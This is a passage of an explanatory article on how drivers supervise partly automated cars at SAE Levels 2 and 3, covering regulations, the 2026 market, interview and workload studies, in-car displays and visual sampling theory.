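# Supervising a partly automated car: monitoring the road and the system in Level 2 and Level 3 driving

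## What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches, but nearly all of them still need a person in the driver's seat. With partial automation (Level 2), the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the car when it goes wrong. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. Millions of people now supervise a machine on their way to work, which was once a job for trained pilots and plant operators.

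The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries, uses a scale from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a typically skilled human could. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has a plainer version for the public. In its *Levels of Automation*, the rule for Level 2 is "you drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person "must be available to take over upon request".

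A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, not to the car. One car can offer a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a Level 2 feature for faster traffic, so the driver's duties may change several times in a single trip.

### Who does what

SAE International divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. This work does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel.

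For sorting features into levels, a coarser division does most of the work. Steering and speed control go together. Detecting and responding to events covers such things as spotting a cyclist, recognising the cyclist as one, and slowing down. Fallback is the job of coping when the system fails or when the car leaves its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Sometimes fallback just means driving on by hand. Sometimes it means getting the car to a safe stop. While a feature is on, J3016 divides the work like this:

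| Part of driving | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | System | System | System |
| Detecting and responding to events | Driver | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Fallback-ready user | System |
| Role of the person in the driver's seat | Driver | Fallback-ready user | Passenger |

The entry for detecting events at Level 2 is "Driver", although a Level 2 car also detects a good deal itself, as it must to follow the car in front. SAE International describes the car's detection and response as limited because there are events that the feature cannot recognise or handle, which the driver must deal with instead. An owner's manual may list some of these events but is unlikely to list them all. The driver therefore has to watch for everything, including the many things the car will handle.

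The table also omits the duty to keep track of the limits of a feature's design domain. Level 3 and Level 4 features must do this themselves and must not operate outside those limits. Level 2 features need not, and J3016 leaves it to the driver to decide when to switch them on and off. If roadworks have erased the lane lines for several kilometres, a Level 3 system that needs those lines should issue a takeover request, but a Level 2 driver may have to notice, unprompted, that the road no longer suits the feature.

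### Dual monitoring is a written requirement

SAE International's standard uses the word "supervise" for the Level 2 driver's job and defines it as monitoring the feature's performance, responding when the feature does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving. In its example, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, notices the gap shrinking in a curve and brakes. This requires dual monitoring, which means watching the traffic and also judging whether the car is handling it correctly.

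International vehicle rules contain the same two duties. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and in force since September 2024, sets the conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed together on a sustained basis. Its introduction states that with driver assistance in general, drivers remain responsible for the vehicle and "shall permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance". It then classes driver control assistance systems as Level 2 and repeats that the driver has to supervise both the system's operation and the vehicle's environment. When the driver starts a manoeuvre and the system only assists, the driver is also responsible for complying with national traffic rules, because the system does not ensure that the manoeuvre does so.

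The regulation binds manufacturers, so this sentence has narrower legal force than the word "shall" suggests. It appears in the introduction, where UNECE also writes that the regulation is not intended to establish requirements for drivers. Manufacturers have to build the car for a driver in that role, check that the driver is engaged, and provide timed warnings when the driver is not. Whether an inattentive driver has broken the law depends on each country's traffic code. Dual monitoring is therefore the written condition on which authorities approve the car, which is weaker than a duty police can enforce but much stronger than advice in a manual. J3016 has even less force, because SAE International offers its levels as descriptions and imposes no requirements.

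A driver who must monitor the road "permanently" is always responsible for monitoring it, but can look away briefly. People who drive by hand glance away to read a sign or tune the radio and still drive competently, and SAE International concludes from this that monitoring does not require looking at the road continuously.

### What Level 3 takes away, and what it leaves

At Level 3, the driver no longer has either monitoring duty. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, states in *Level 3 Automated Driving* that the driver has "no obligation to monitor the driving environment" or to supervise the feature while it is driving. A licensed driver must still be available to resume driving.

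As long as a Level 3 system has no fault, finding and avoiding objects is the system's job alone. Koopman (2021), in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, calls it a common misconception that the user should still partly watch the traffic in case the car misses something. If the car fails to detect a pallet in the lane while the user is reading, the user has not neglected any duty that J3016 assigns to a human.

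A Level 3 user still needs what SAE International calls receptivity, the ability to turn one's attention reliably and appropriately to a stimulus when it comes. In the standard's example, a person notices a phone ringing without having listened for it. A Level 3 user can likewise respond to an alert without having watched for one. The user has to be receptive to takeover requests ("requests to intervene" in J3016) and to evident vehicle failures that affect driving. If a tyre bursts and drags the car to the left, the user should feel it and act. The user is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror, since the system can drive without it.

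These cues give the driver very different amounts of time to respond. After a takeover request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. In one of J3016's examples, a car with a failed radar sensor issues the request, slows down and keeps driving while the user gets ready. In the matching example for simple driver assistance, a steering feature loses a camera, displays a message and switches off at the same moment, so the driver must steer at once. An interview in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), describes a stricter requirement for Level 3, under which the car must get through every safety-critical and time-critical situation before giving back control, because handing over in the middle of an emergency makes no sense. According to the interview, German law already contained that rule.

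J3016's minimum requirements for Level 3 are weakest on mechanical failures. Koopman points out that when a failure counts as evident, the system need not give any warning or grace period, so a person watching a film may have to respond instantly to a lost wheel. Drivers also differ in what is evident to them. Some carry on with a flat tyre, or with smoke pouring from the back of the car, and seem not to notice. This criticism of the minimum requirements looks correct, and the standard's own burst-tyre example supports it. A manufacturer can do better by designing the car to detect such failures and stop by itself. The criticism does not mean that the user has to monitor the road, however. The user's remaining duty is small and seldom arises, but it is hard to perform well while watching a film.

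Under J3016, a Level 3 system is not guaranteed to keep the car safe if the user fails to respond to a request to take over. Some Level 3 cars may be able to pull onto the hard shoulder, and others may stop in their lane. A system that can always bring the car to a safe stop without human help is Level 4. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" under the standard, because the levels describe the role that designers assigned to the user, whatever the user's condition.

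### Why the two levels can feel alike

Little of this is visible from the driver's seat. At either level, the car steers itself, stays in its lane and keeps its distance. The levels differ in who has to catch a mistake, and that difference doesn't show on a drive without mistakes. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level, which expresses the manufacturer's design intention.

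What a car can do is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. Mercedes-Benz has announced a hands-free motorway feature that works at up to 130 km/h and can start lane changes itself (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*), but the driver must always be ready to take over. Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system, ran at no more than 64 km/h in the version for Nevada and California. Judged by speed and skill alone, the hands-free feature would seem the more automated of the two, though it needs constant supervision. Some Level 2 cars also brake to a halt if the driver stops responding, as a Level 3 car might.

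Experience can make the confusion worse. UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they will supervise it over time, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". A driver whose Level 2 feature has made no error in a thousand kilometres may start to behave like a Level 3 user, but the car is not designed for a driver who stops monitoring the road.

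### Some terms from human-factors research

Two things at stake here are the driver's situation awareness and mental workload, terms used by researchers who study how people work with machines. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A motorway driver who sees a van closing fast on a slow lorry and expects the van to pull out has good situation awareness. *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited attention that a task takes up. It rises when a driver moves from an empty road to a busy one in the rain, and a driver who was chatting may fall silent.

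*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, such as a deer stepping out on a forest road at night. It tends to fade over time, so after an hour without a deer, a driver may be slower to notice the next one, or miss it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

A person is *out of the loop* when they are neither controlling the car nor following events closely enough to step in promptly. Passengers experience this when they look up from a phone as the car brakes hard and need a moment to work out what is going on. A Level 2 driver who is out of the loop is failing at the task, whereas a Level 3 user is allowed to be out of the loop but may have only seconds to get back into it.

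### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 2 is now common. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had it by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and 34.2% of models offered a version that follows a navigation route. A mandatory national standard will apply to such systems from 1 January 2027, with requirements for user instructions and training, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

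For years, Tesla's basic package was Autopilot, which combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, a lane-centring function. In January 2026 the company announced that new cars would no longer include Autosteer. Customers who want the car to steer now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can follow a route on nearly all roads, including city streets. It is still a Level 2 system, so "Supervised" describes the driver's job more accurately than "Full Self-Driving" does. In Europe, Tesla markets the product as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

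Level 3 has meanwhile retreated in Europe and the United States. Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, making it the first production Level 3 system that could legally be used on public roads, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. According to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, it worked only in congested motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on roads with high-definition maps, and it cost German buyers between €5,000 and €9,000. Mercedes dropped it from the new S-Class in January 2026 and from the revised EQS, and is concentrating on Level 2.

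BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that the company cites weak demand and is continuing development. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system before launch, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The same article cites a market analyst's explanation that Level 3 works in too few places, costs too much and gets too little use. After these withdrawals, it is hard to name a Level 3 car that a private buyer in Europe or the United States can clearly still order new.

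China is moving towards Level 3, so far mostly through pilots and tests. The industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, an Arcfox saloon made by BAIC, has run in a pilot fleet since January 2026 on designated routes, including an airport expressway in Beijing. The fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, according to Xinhua. Volkswagen is testing on public roads in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027 (People's Daily Online, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026). BYD has a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h, nearly twice Drive Pilot's American limit (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).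 The UN covers automated driving in a separate 2026 regulation.

General Motors is the next candidate in the United States. Its "eyes-off" system is due first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV, and then on petrol SUVs and pickups. Walford (2026) notes in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that the company gave no date for the wider rollout.

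## Watching the road and the car's decisions at once

A Level 2 driver has to monitor both the road and the system. Monitoring the system is the stranger task because most of what it does is out of sight. The driver can see a van on the slip road, but mostly has to work out whether the car has detected the van and what the car is about to do.

To supervise the car, the driver reads the traffic, infers what the car has detected, predicts what it will do, compares that with what it should do, and decides whether to act. This takes almost no time on an empty road, where the driver can usually leave the car alone, but it is difficult at a motorway merge.

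### A van on the slip road

Suppose a car is doing 110 km/h in the inside lane with a Level 2 feature on. A van is coming down the slip road at 90 km/h, 40 metres ahead, with about 200 metres left before its lane runs out. If neither vehicle changes speed, the car will draw level with the van in about seven seconds, roughly when the van has to merge. Another vehicle is just behind in the next lane, so the car can't move over.

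Reading the traffic is part of ordinary driving. The driver can see the van, its indicator, the end of the slip road and, in the mirror, the vehicle in the next lane. The driver has to guess what the van driver intends to do, but any experienced driver has made that guess thousands of times.

It is harder to know what the car has detected. If the car has a screen that shows nearby vehicles, seeing a van in the right place on the screen is good evidence that the sensors have detected it, but much weaker evidence that the software predicts it will pull in. If the van doesn't appear, the car may have missed it, or the screen may only show vehicles in certain lanes.

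Then the driver has to predict what the car will do next. The car is holding 110 km/h, and until it slows, the driver can't see whether it is about to ease off or keep its speed. The only real guide is how this car has behaved at other merges.

To judge the car's behaviour, the driver also needs their own plan, which here is probably to ease off the accelerator now and let the van in. The driver then compares what the car does with that plan. A difference isn't always an error, since the car might brake later and harder than the driver would like and still leave a safe gap.

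The driver must then decide whether to brake or wait to see what the car does. The gap is closing at about 5.5 metres per second, so each second of waiting uses up about a seventh of the original 40 metres. Braking at once is safe, but a driver who brakes at every merge gets little out of the automation. The driver also can't count on a warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an overtaking experiment in which the car follows a path that would take it into a neighbouring vehicle, without alerting the driver.

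Someone driving manually has far less to work out, because they know whether they have seen a van and whether they have decided to slow down. Automation takes over the steering and pedals, but the driver then has to guess what the car has detected and what it will do.

Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, describe the cognitive control hypothesis, which holds that well-practised skills, such as staying in lane or keeping a gap, run almost automatically and take little mental effort. A Level 2 feature mainly replaces those skills. If the theory is right, supervising should not reduce an experienced driver's mental workload compared with driving by hand.

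### What Tesla drivers say about supervising

Some drivers describe a need to monitor the road and the system together. This was one of the themes Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) identified in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, based on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. All of them had used the system for at least six months. The interviews took place over Zoom between March and July 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. They covered driving habits, trust, how people managed risk, and moments when they had felt helpless while taking over.

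A software developer with two years' experience of the system said "you have to be alert in a different way than normal driving". He had to check the car for mistakes while watching the traffic, which he said made "almost 2 sets of drivers". Another participant called it "babysitting". A military officer who had monitored aircraft systems was "always looking for it to make a mistake", even when the car was driving well.

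One driver, a doctor, had to steer by hand at a merge because the "car didn't see the other cars coming in". That explanation is a guess, since the car may have detected the other vehicles and misjudged the gap, and the driver had no sure way to tell. The driver had to steer in either case, but the cause could matter at the next merge, because a car that misses vehicles needs a different kind of watching from one that detects them and merges anyway.

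Predicting what the car will do gets easier with practice. One participant knew "what it's going to do most of the time" and had learned to press the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction. But the same person described junctions they had driven through a hundred times, where the car behaved identically 98 times and then did something different "out of the blue". Familiarity doesn't help with an error like that, and the 98 good runs make it harder to be ready for it. Several drivers therefore used the system only where they found it predictable, typically on motorways and long trips.

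Software updates undo some of this learning. After an update, one driver said, "you had to restart each trust again", finding out afresh what the car could and couldn't do. Manual driving has no real equivalent, since a person's own habits don't change overnight. Updates even affected the research: Mukherjee and colleagues stopped at 17 interviews partly because newer software would have meant that participants were describing different systems. (Their other reason was that the interviews had stopped turning up much that was new.)

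The 17 participants were keen users. Fifteen reported using the system at least 90% of the time, and ten named YouTube among their sources of information about it. The researchers recruited through social media, direct approaches and personal referrals, and their entry criteria excluded anyone who had tried the system and given up. The interviews are also more than two years old, and the software changes every few months. They show convincingly that some drivers experience supervision as a separate job, but they can't show how common this experience is or how much effort supervision takes.

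Participants gave conflicting accounts of how much effort driving with the system takes. Several found it "less draining" than driving by hand, and one had driven about a mile of a 600-mile trip by hand. The man who spoke of two sets of drivers also described falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway.

### How researchers measure the burden

Researchers test whether supervising is more or less work than driving by comparing the same tasks on the same roads with the automation on and off. They measure mental workload in several ways, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences between these measures.

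The *detection-response task* measures spare attention. Every three to five seconds the driver feels a buzz, hears a tone or sees a light, and presses a small switch strapped to a finger. Someone with plenty of spare attention responds quickly and rarely misses a signal. In one experiment on American interstates, described below, people took 354 milliseconds on average to respond in a parked car and 450 while driving.

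Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, and the intervals between beats tend to become more even, but talking, moving and breathing also affect the heart. People's bodies differ too, and *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026), which reports tests of a Level 2 car on public highways, criticises existing driver monitoring for applying one model to everyone. The better workload experiments therefore compare each driver's readings in one mode with the same driver's readings in the other.

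*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually look at two rhythms. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, grow stronger at the front of the head as mental effort increases. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, grow weaker at the back of the head as a person engages more with what they see.

Finally, researchers can ask drivers about their workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index. Drivers rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers often convert the result to a percentage.

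The detection-response task alone can't distinguish a busy driver from a drowsy one, because both respond slowly. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this in *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* before presenting their results. They expected slower responses and more misses whether automation overloaded drivers or made them drowsy. Researchers therefore need other evidence to interpret a slow response.

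### Higher, lower or unchanged

Stapel and colleagues tested 16 people in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways in March 2017. Eight were Tesla owners with experience of Autopilot and eight had never used driving automation. Each drove by hand and with Autopilot on Amsterdam's busy ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway between Almere and Lelystad. A safety instructor sat beside them and had told them beforehand to look out for things the automation might not handle, such as faint lane markings, and for moments when the car did something they would not do.

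The ratings and the response times went in different directions. Some data were missing, so these averages come from 15 people for the ratings and 14 for the responses:

| Drivers and road | Rated workload, by hand | Rated workload, Autopilot | Response time, by hand | Response time, Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla owners, busy road | 48% | 24% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Tesla owners, quiet road | 32% | 10% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
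| Newcomers, busy road | 43% | 43% | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet road | 30% | 25% | 420 ms | 451 ms |

On the ring road, the owners felt that Autopilot halved their workload, yet they responded more slowly with it on. Across all participants, responses were 38 milliseconds slower with Autopilot (64 on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one). Autopilot showed no effect on heart rate.

A delay of 38 milliseconds is harmless in itself, since a car at 100 km/h covers about a metre in that time, but it indicates how much attention supervising takes. Responses were 99 milliseconds slower on the busy road than on the quiet one, and changing lanes on the busy road added roughly 250 milliseconds. The type of road therefore affected drivers' spare attention more than whether they were driving or supervising.

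In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity funded partly by motoring clubs, published a much larger study by Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah. Seventy-one people aged 21 to 64 drove up to four cars each, from Cadillac, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo, on two interstates near Salt Lake City, the busy, fairly straight I-15 and the quieter I-80, which winds through mountains. Drivers took an average of 474 milliseconds to respond to a buzz when driving by hand and 486 with Level 2 on, and they caught 96% and 95% of the buzzes respectively. Heart rate differed by at most a tenth of a beat per minute. Alpha waves were very slightly weaker with automation, which suggests slightly more visual engagement, and drivers reported being a little more nervous (1.86 against 1.68 on a five-point scale).

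Several of these differences were statistically significant, but the largest explained only 2.7% of the variation in its measure. The researchers concluded that workload did not differ meaningfully, which seems right given such small effects.

Those drivers were new to Level 2, so the next question was what practice would do. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, trained 30 newcomers and tested them on the same two interstates. Each then took home one of five Level 2 cars, commuted in it for six to eight weeks, and came back for the same test. These are the average response times in milliseconds:

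| Road | When tested | By hand | Level 2 | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, straighter | Before practice | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| I-15, straighter | After practice | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| I-80, winding | Before practice | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| I-80, winding | After practice | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Practice more than halved the extra delay on the straighter road but barely changed it on the winding one. The EEG showed no effect of automation or of practice.

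In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (2023), Kim, Revell and colleagues reported on eight people who drove three Level 2 cars on highways and in towns. In questionnaires, the drivers rated partly automated driving as more work than manual driving. Workload ratings were also higher in town than on the highway, and higher among less experienced drivers. The researchers advise caution because the study had only eight participants.

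In an earlier study by Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, by contrast, participants supervising a Tesla on Autopilot on a motorway rated their workload at only 19% on average, and the ratings fell over time. But supervising was about as easy as it can be in this study, because the participants were, according to Stapel and colleagues, professional drivers who had practised on a test track and were following a lead vehicle.

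Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. About half the studies took place on real roads and half in simulators. They put the results on a common scale, on which 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Overall, mental workload was 0.04 higher in manual driving than with Level 2, a negligible difference (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). Behavioural measures, nearly all from the detection-response task, suggested slightly higher workload with Level 2, by 0.13. Physiological measures showed no difference. Questionnaire ratings of workload were 0.23 higher for manual driving, but this difference could be due to chance.

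This pooled result is not independent of the others, because it includes the studies by Stapel and Kim and papers on the drivers from both Utah experiments. In one of those papers, Lohani and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from the same 71 people as the 2020 study and found no difference in response time. The 12-millisecond effect is weak evidence because it is small and depends on the analysis.

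### Why the studies disagree

Road complexity explains less of automation's effect on drivers than one might expect. In the Dutch experiment, Autopilot slowed responses more on the busy road, which is what should happen if merging traffic gives a supervisor more to infer and predict, but the difference between the roads narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). In the 2020 Utah study, the effect of automation was the same on both interstates. In 2023 it was nearly the same on both until the drivers had practised. Busy or winding roads clearly make driving harder in either mode, but it is less certain that they make supervising harder than driving.

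Experience explains more, though mainly how hard the work feels. The Tesla owners in the Netherlands felt a large drop in workload with Autopilot and the newcomers felt almost none, yet Stapel and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much Autopilot slowed their responses. Heikoop's participants don't fit this pattern, since they had never used automated steering before and still found it easy. The older simulator studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed in 2014 don't fit it either, because newcomers in them reported a clear reduction in workload. Stapel's team suspect that people relax easily in simulators because nothing can hit them.

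The choice of measure matters most. Vasta and Biondi found that results differed significantly by type of measure. Ratings also depended on whether drivers had a side task. When both modes included one, people rated manual driving as clearly more work, by 0.58, compared with a difference of 0.06 when neither did. This makes sense if automation mainly frees the hands and eyes, which helps someone operating a touchscreen more than someone who is only watching the road.

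Less physical effort can't fully explain the Tesla owners' low ratings, because they rated all six items lower, including mental demand. They may have misjudged their own effort, which is how Stapel's team interpreted the mismatch. Or they may have liked their cars, since the team recruited them from a Tesla forum and admits that general satisfaction could have influenced the ratings.

The null results from heart monitors deserve little weight. In the Dutch study, heart rate did not differ between Amsterdam's ring road and an almost featureless motorway, although ratings and response times clearly did. In Utah in 2020, heart rate did not differ between the two interstates, but response times again did. A measure that misses a difference that large can't be relied on to detect the subtler one between driving and supervising. EEG did somewhat better, with alpha waves differing between the roads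 in both Utah studies.

The slower responses could mean that supervising takes more attention, or that it makes people drowsy. Drowsiness is unlikely to explain the Dutch drivers' delay. They rated themselves no sleepier with Autopilot on, their responses didn't slow as the test went on, and the delay was larger in heavy traffic, which should make a bored driver more alert. The test in each condition also lasted only ten minutes, short enough to avoid most of the decline in alertness that comes with long periods of monitoring.

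The effect of practice in Utah is harder to interpret. Drivers responded faster on I-15 after six weeks, which Strayer and colleagues took to mean that they were paying less attention to the driving task. It is equally plausible that the drivers had become better at supervising and needed less attention to do it well. The detection-response task cannot distinguish between these explanations, because efficient and lax supervisors both have attention to spare.

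The largest gap in the evidence is that neither the Dutch nor the Utah experiments measured how well people checked the car's decisions. Stapel's team had hoped to use eye tracking to assess how well drivers monitored, but the software kept crashing and they got full recordings from only two people. A driver who watched the traffic but trusted the car without checking its decisions could do very well on every measure of workload.

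Participants probably supervised properly because someone was sitting next to them. The Utah researchers also rode along, and Stapel's team describe their results as the workload of supervision "under intended use". When the 30 Utah commuters drove without a researcher in the car, system warnings became more frequent as they gained experience, which the researchers take as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. The commuters also reported becoming more comfortable letting their minds wander.

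Overall, the evidence suggests that supervising a Level 2 car properly takes about as much attention as driving it, and perhaps a little more for beginners. Experienced users often feel that it takes much less, which may partly reflect skill or physical comfort. But none of these studies shows that supervisors have more attention to spare, and a driver who acts on the feeling will probably check the car's decisions less, because nobody can see them skip that part.

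### Showing the driver what the car has detected

If much of the driver's work is guessing what the car has detected and what it will do next, the car could display this information. A screen can mark the vehicles that the sensors have detected and show how confident the system is, for example by fading a lane line that the camera barely detects. It can also show the car's planned path or signal that the car is about to slow down.

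At the merge, displaying the car's plan would probably help most, because the driver can already see the van but can't see what the car will do. If the display signals five seconds before the two vehicles draw level that the car will yield, the driver doesn't have to spend those seconds waiting for it to slow. If the display shows that the car will hold its speed, the driver can brake while there is still room.

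Showing the car's confidence is of limited use because it can't warn the driver about a van the car has failed to detect. The screen will show a clear lane, and the driver has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing a warning. Drivers also have to know what the symbols mean. The instructor in Stapel's study explained them before each drive, but Mukherjee and colleagues found Tesla users who were unsure about basic indicators and had learned mostly from other owners.

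The main objection is that a screen gives the driver another thing to watch. Two experiments that Vasta and Biondi summarise support this. In a study of 33 people on real roads, Kraft and colleagues (2018) found that those using Level 2 looked at a display for longer, and at the road for less time, than those driving by hand. In a simulator study of 26 people, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same shift towards a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view. Moving the information closer to the line of sight evidently didn't stop drivers looking at it instead of the road. Across the studies they pooled, Vasta and Biondi found that Level 2 increased glances at the instrument panel by 0.66 on their scale, a medium-to-large effect.

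They count the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving, which is debatable for a Level 2 driver. Someone who looks down to check whether the car has detected the van is monitoring the system, which is half of the job, but can't watch the road at the same time. At the merge, the gap shrinks by 5.5 metres during a one-second glance. Whether the glance is worth that depends on whether it helps the driver catch errors sooner, which can't be determined from figures on where people look.

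Some information could reach the driver by touch instead. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores using vibrations to inform drivers about road conditions while they are busy with another task. Vibrations leave the eyes free but carry much less detail than a picture. A vibration might prompt the driver to look up, but it could not easily convey which of four nearby vehicles the car has failed to detect.

The other objection is that openness makes people anxious. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Omeiza and colleagues (2025) found that very specific explanations of a car's actions can reveal its errors and increase anxiety without making people feel any safer. This would be a drawback for a passenger but may be partly a benefit for a supervisor, who has good reason to be uneasy after learning that the car misread a lorry. One of the Tesla drivers reported being "more alert" after an unexpected manoeuvre,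 and another supervised more closely after the car got too near to other traffic. Anxiety doesn't help when the errors are harmless. If the screen keeps misplacing parked cars that pose no danger, the driver will either worry needlessly or learn to ignore the screen, and may then miss it when the screen shows an empty lane where there is a van.

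## Deciding how often to look

A Level 2 driver has to look away from the road to check what the car has detected, but learns less about the car by never checking. Most drivers also want to look at other things, such as the navigation map, a child in the back or a phone. They have to decide, usually without thinking about it, how long they can go without watching the road or the system.

Frequent looks take effort and interrupt anything else the driver is doing, but a driver who looks rarely may discover a problem late and then need extra time to understand it. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this trade-off decades ago, mostly for pilots and plant operators watching instrument panels, and much of it also applies to cars.

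### Losing track between looks

Suppose a driver at 110 km/h looks down for three seconds, with a lorry ahead and a car alongside in the next lane. When the driver looks up, 92 metres later, the lorry's brake lights are on and the car is no longer in view. It may have dropped back, taken the exit or moved into the blind spot, so the driver has to check the mirrors and look over a shoulder before changing lanes. This is loss of continuity, in which the driver loses track of how the situation developed between looks and must work it out again.

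Human memory makes this hard to avoid. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, reviewed what psychologists knew about people who supervise automatic systems. A person can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but usually only about three when new items keep replacing old ones. Busy motorways often have more than three vehicles that matter.

Traffic is partly predictable, though. A lorry doing 90 km/h now will probably be doing about 90 in two seconds, so a look stays useful for a while, depending on how quickly the traffic changes.

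### How fast the scene changes

John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, used a result from communications engineering to work out how often a person needs to look. Reconstructing a varying signal from separate readings requires at least twice as many readings per second as the signal's *bandwidth*, the highest frequency at which it varies. A person watching a signal of bandwidth W therefore needs to look at least 2W times per second. If the gap to the car in front widens and narrows at most once every ten seconds, its bandwidth is 0.1 Hz and the driver needs to look at least every five seconds. In stop-start traffic, where the gap might widen and narrow every four seconds, the driver needs to look at least every two seconds.

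In Senders's first published experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths (W) from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the number of times per second that the students looked at each dial closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W, not far from 2W.

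The match was much worse with six dials. After at least ten hours of training, five high-school students had looking rates that followed the line 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked too often at the slow dials and too seldom at the fast ones. Both sets of dials had a combined bandwidth of 1.2 Hz, so the theorem required a total of 2.4 looks per second for each set. But the number of dials to keep in mind differed, and Senders suspected that people forgot where the slow pointers had been and went back to check. If so, they were losing continuity in about the simplest setting possible.

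He also considered that people might read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the number of looks they need, from 2W to W. But this can't explain why the four-dial and six-dial results differed. A driver can do the same by noticing how fast a gap is closing.

Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar at every crossing. The results were very close to the original ones, with a line of 0.21 + 0.61W in the first video and 0.19 + 0.68W in the last, although the students had practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial.

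The Delft team could also see what a pointer was doing when someone looked at it, which Senders couldn't. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. A fast-moving pointer also attracted looks, even on a dial that usually moved slowly. So when people look next depends on what they last saw and what they notice from the corner of the eye, rather than on a fixed schedule. Senders, Elkind and colleagues had already proposed in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966) that the wait before the next look depends on the last reading.

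The effort of moving the eyes also mattered. The slope was 1.00W when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, but it could fall as low as 0.38W when they were at the corners. People evidently limit even eye movements of only ten degrees or so, which is a reason to expect a driver to neglect a screen low in the dashboard.

For a Level 2 driver, the theorem works much better for traffic than for the car's decisions. It gives a minimum rate of looking for anything that varies continuously, like the gap to a lorry. But a car may keep perfectly to its lane for a thousand kilometres and then steer towards a barrier. For nearly all of that distance it looks like a dial that never moves, and the driver can't tell from its steady behaviour how fast an error will develop.

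### What a look is worth

In *On how often the supervisor should sample* (1970), MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan weighed the costs and benefits of each look. Each look has a cost, so waiting longer between looks lowers the average cost per second. But the information from a look loses value as it ages, until it is no better than a guess from long-run averages.

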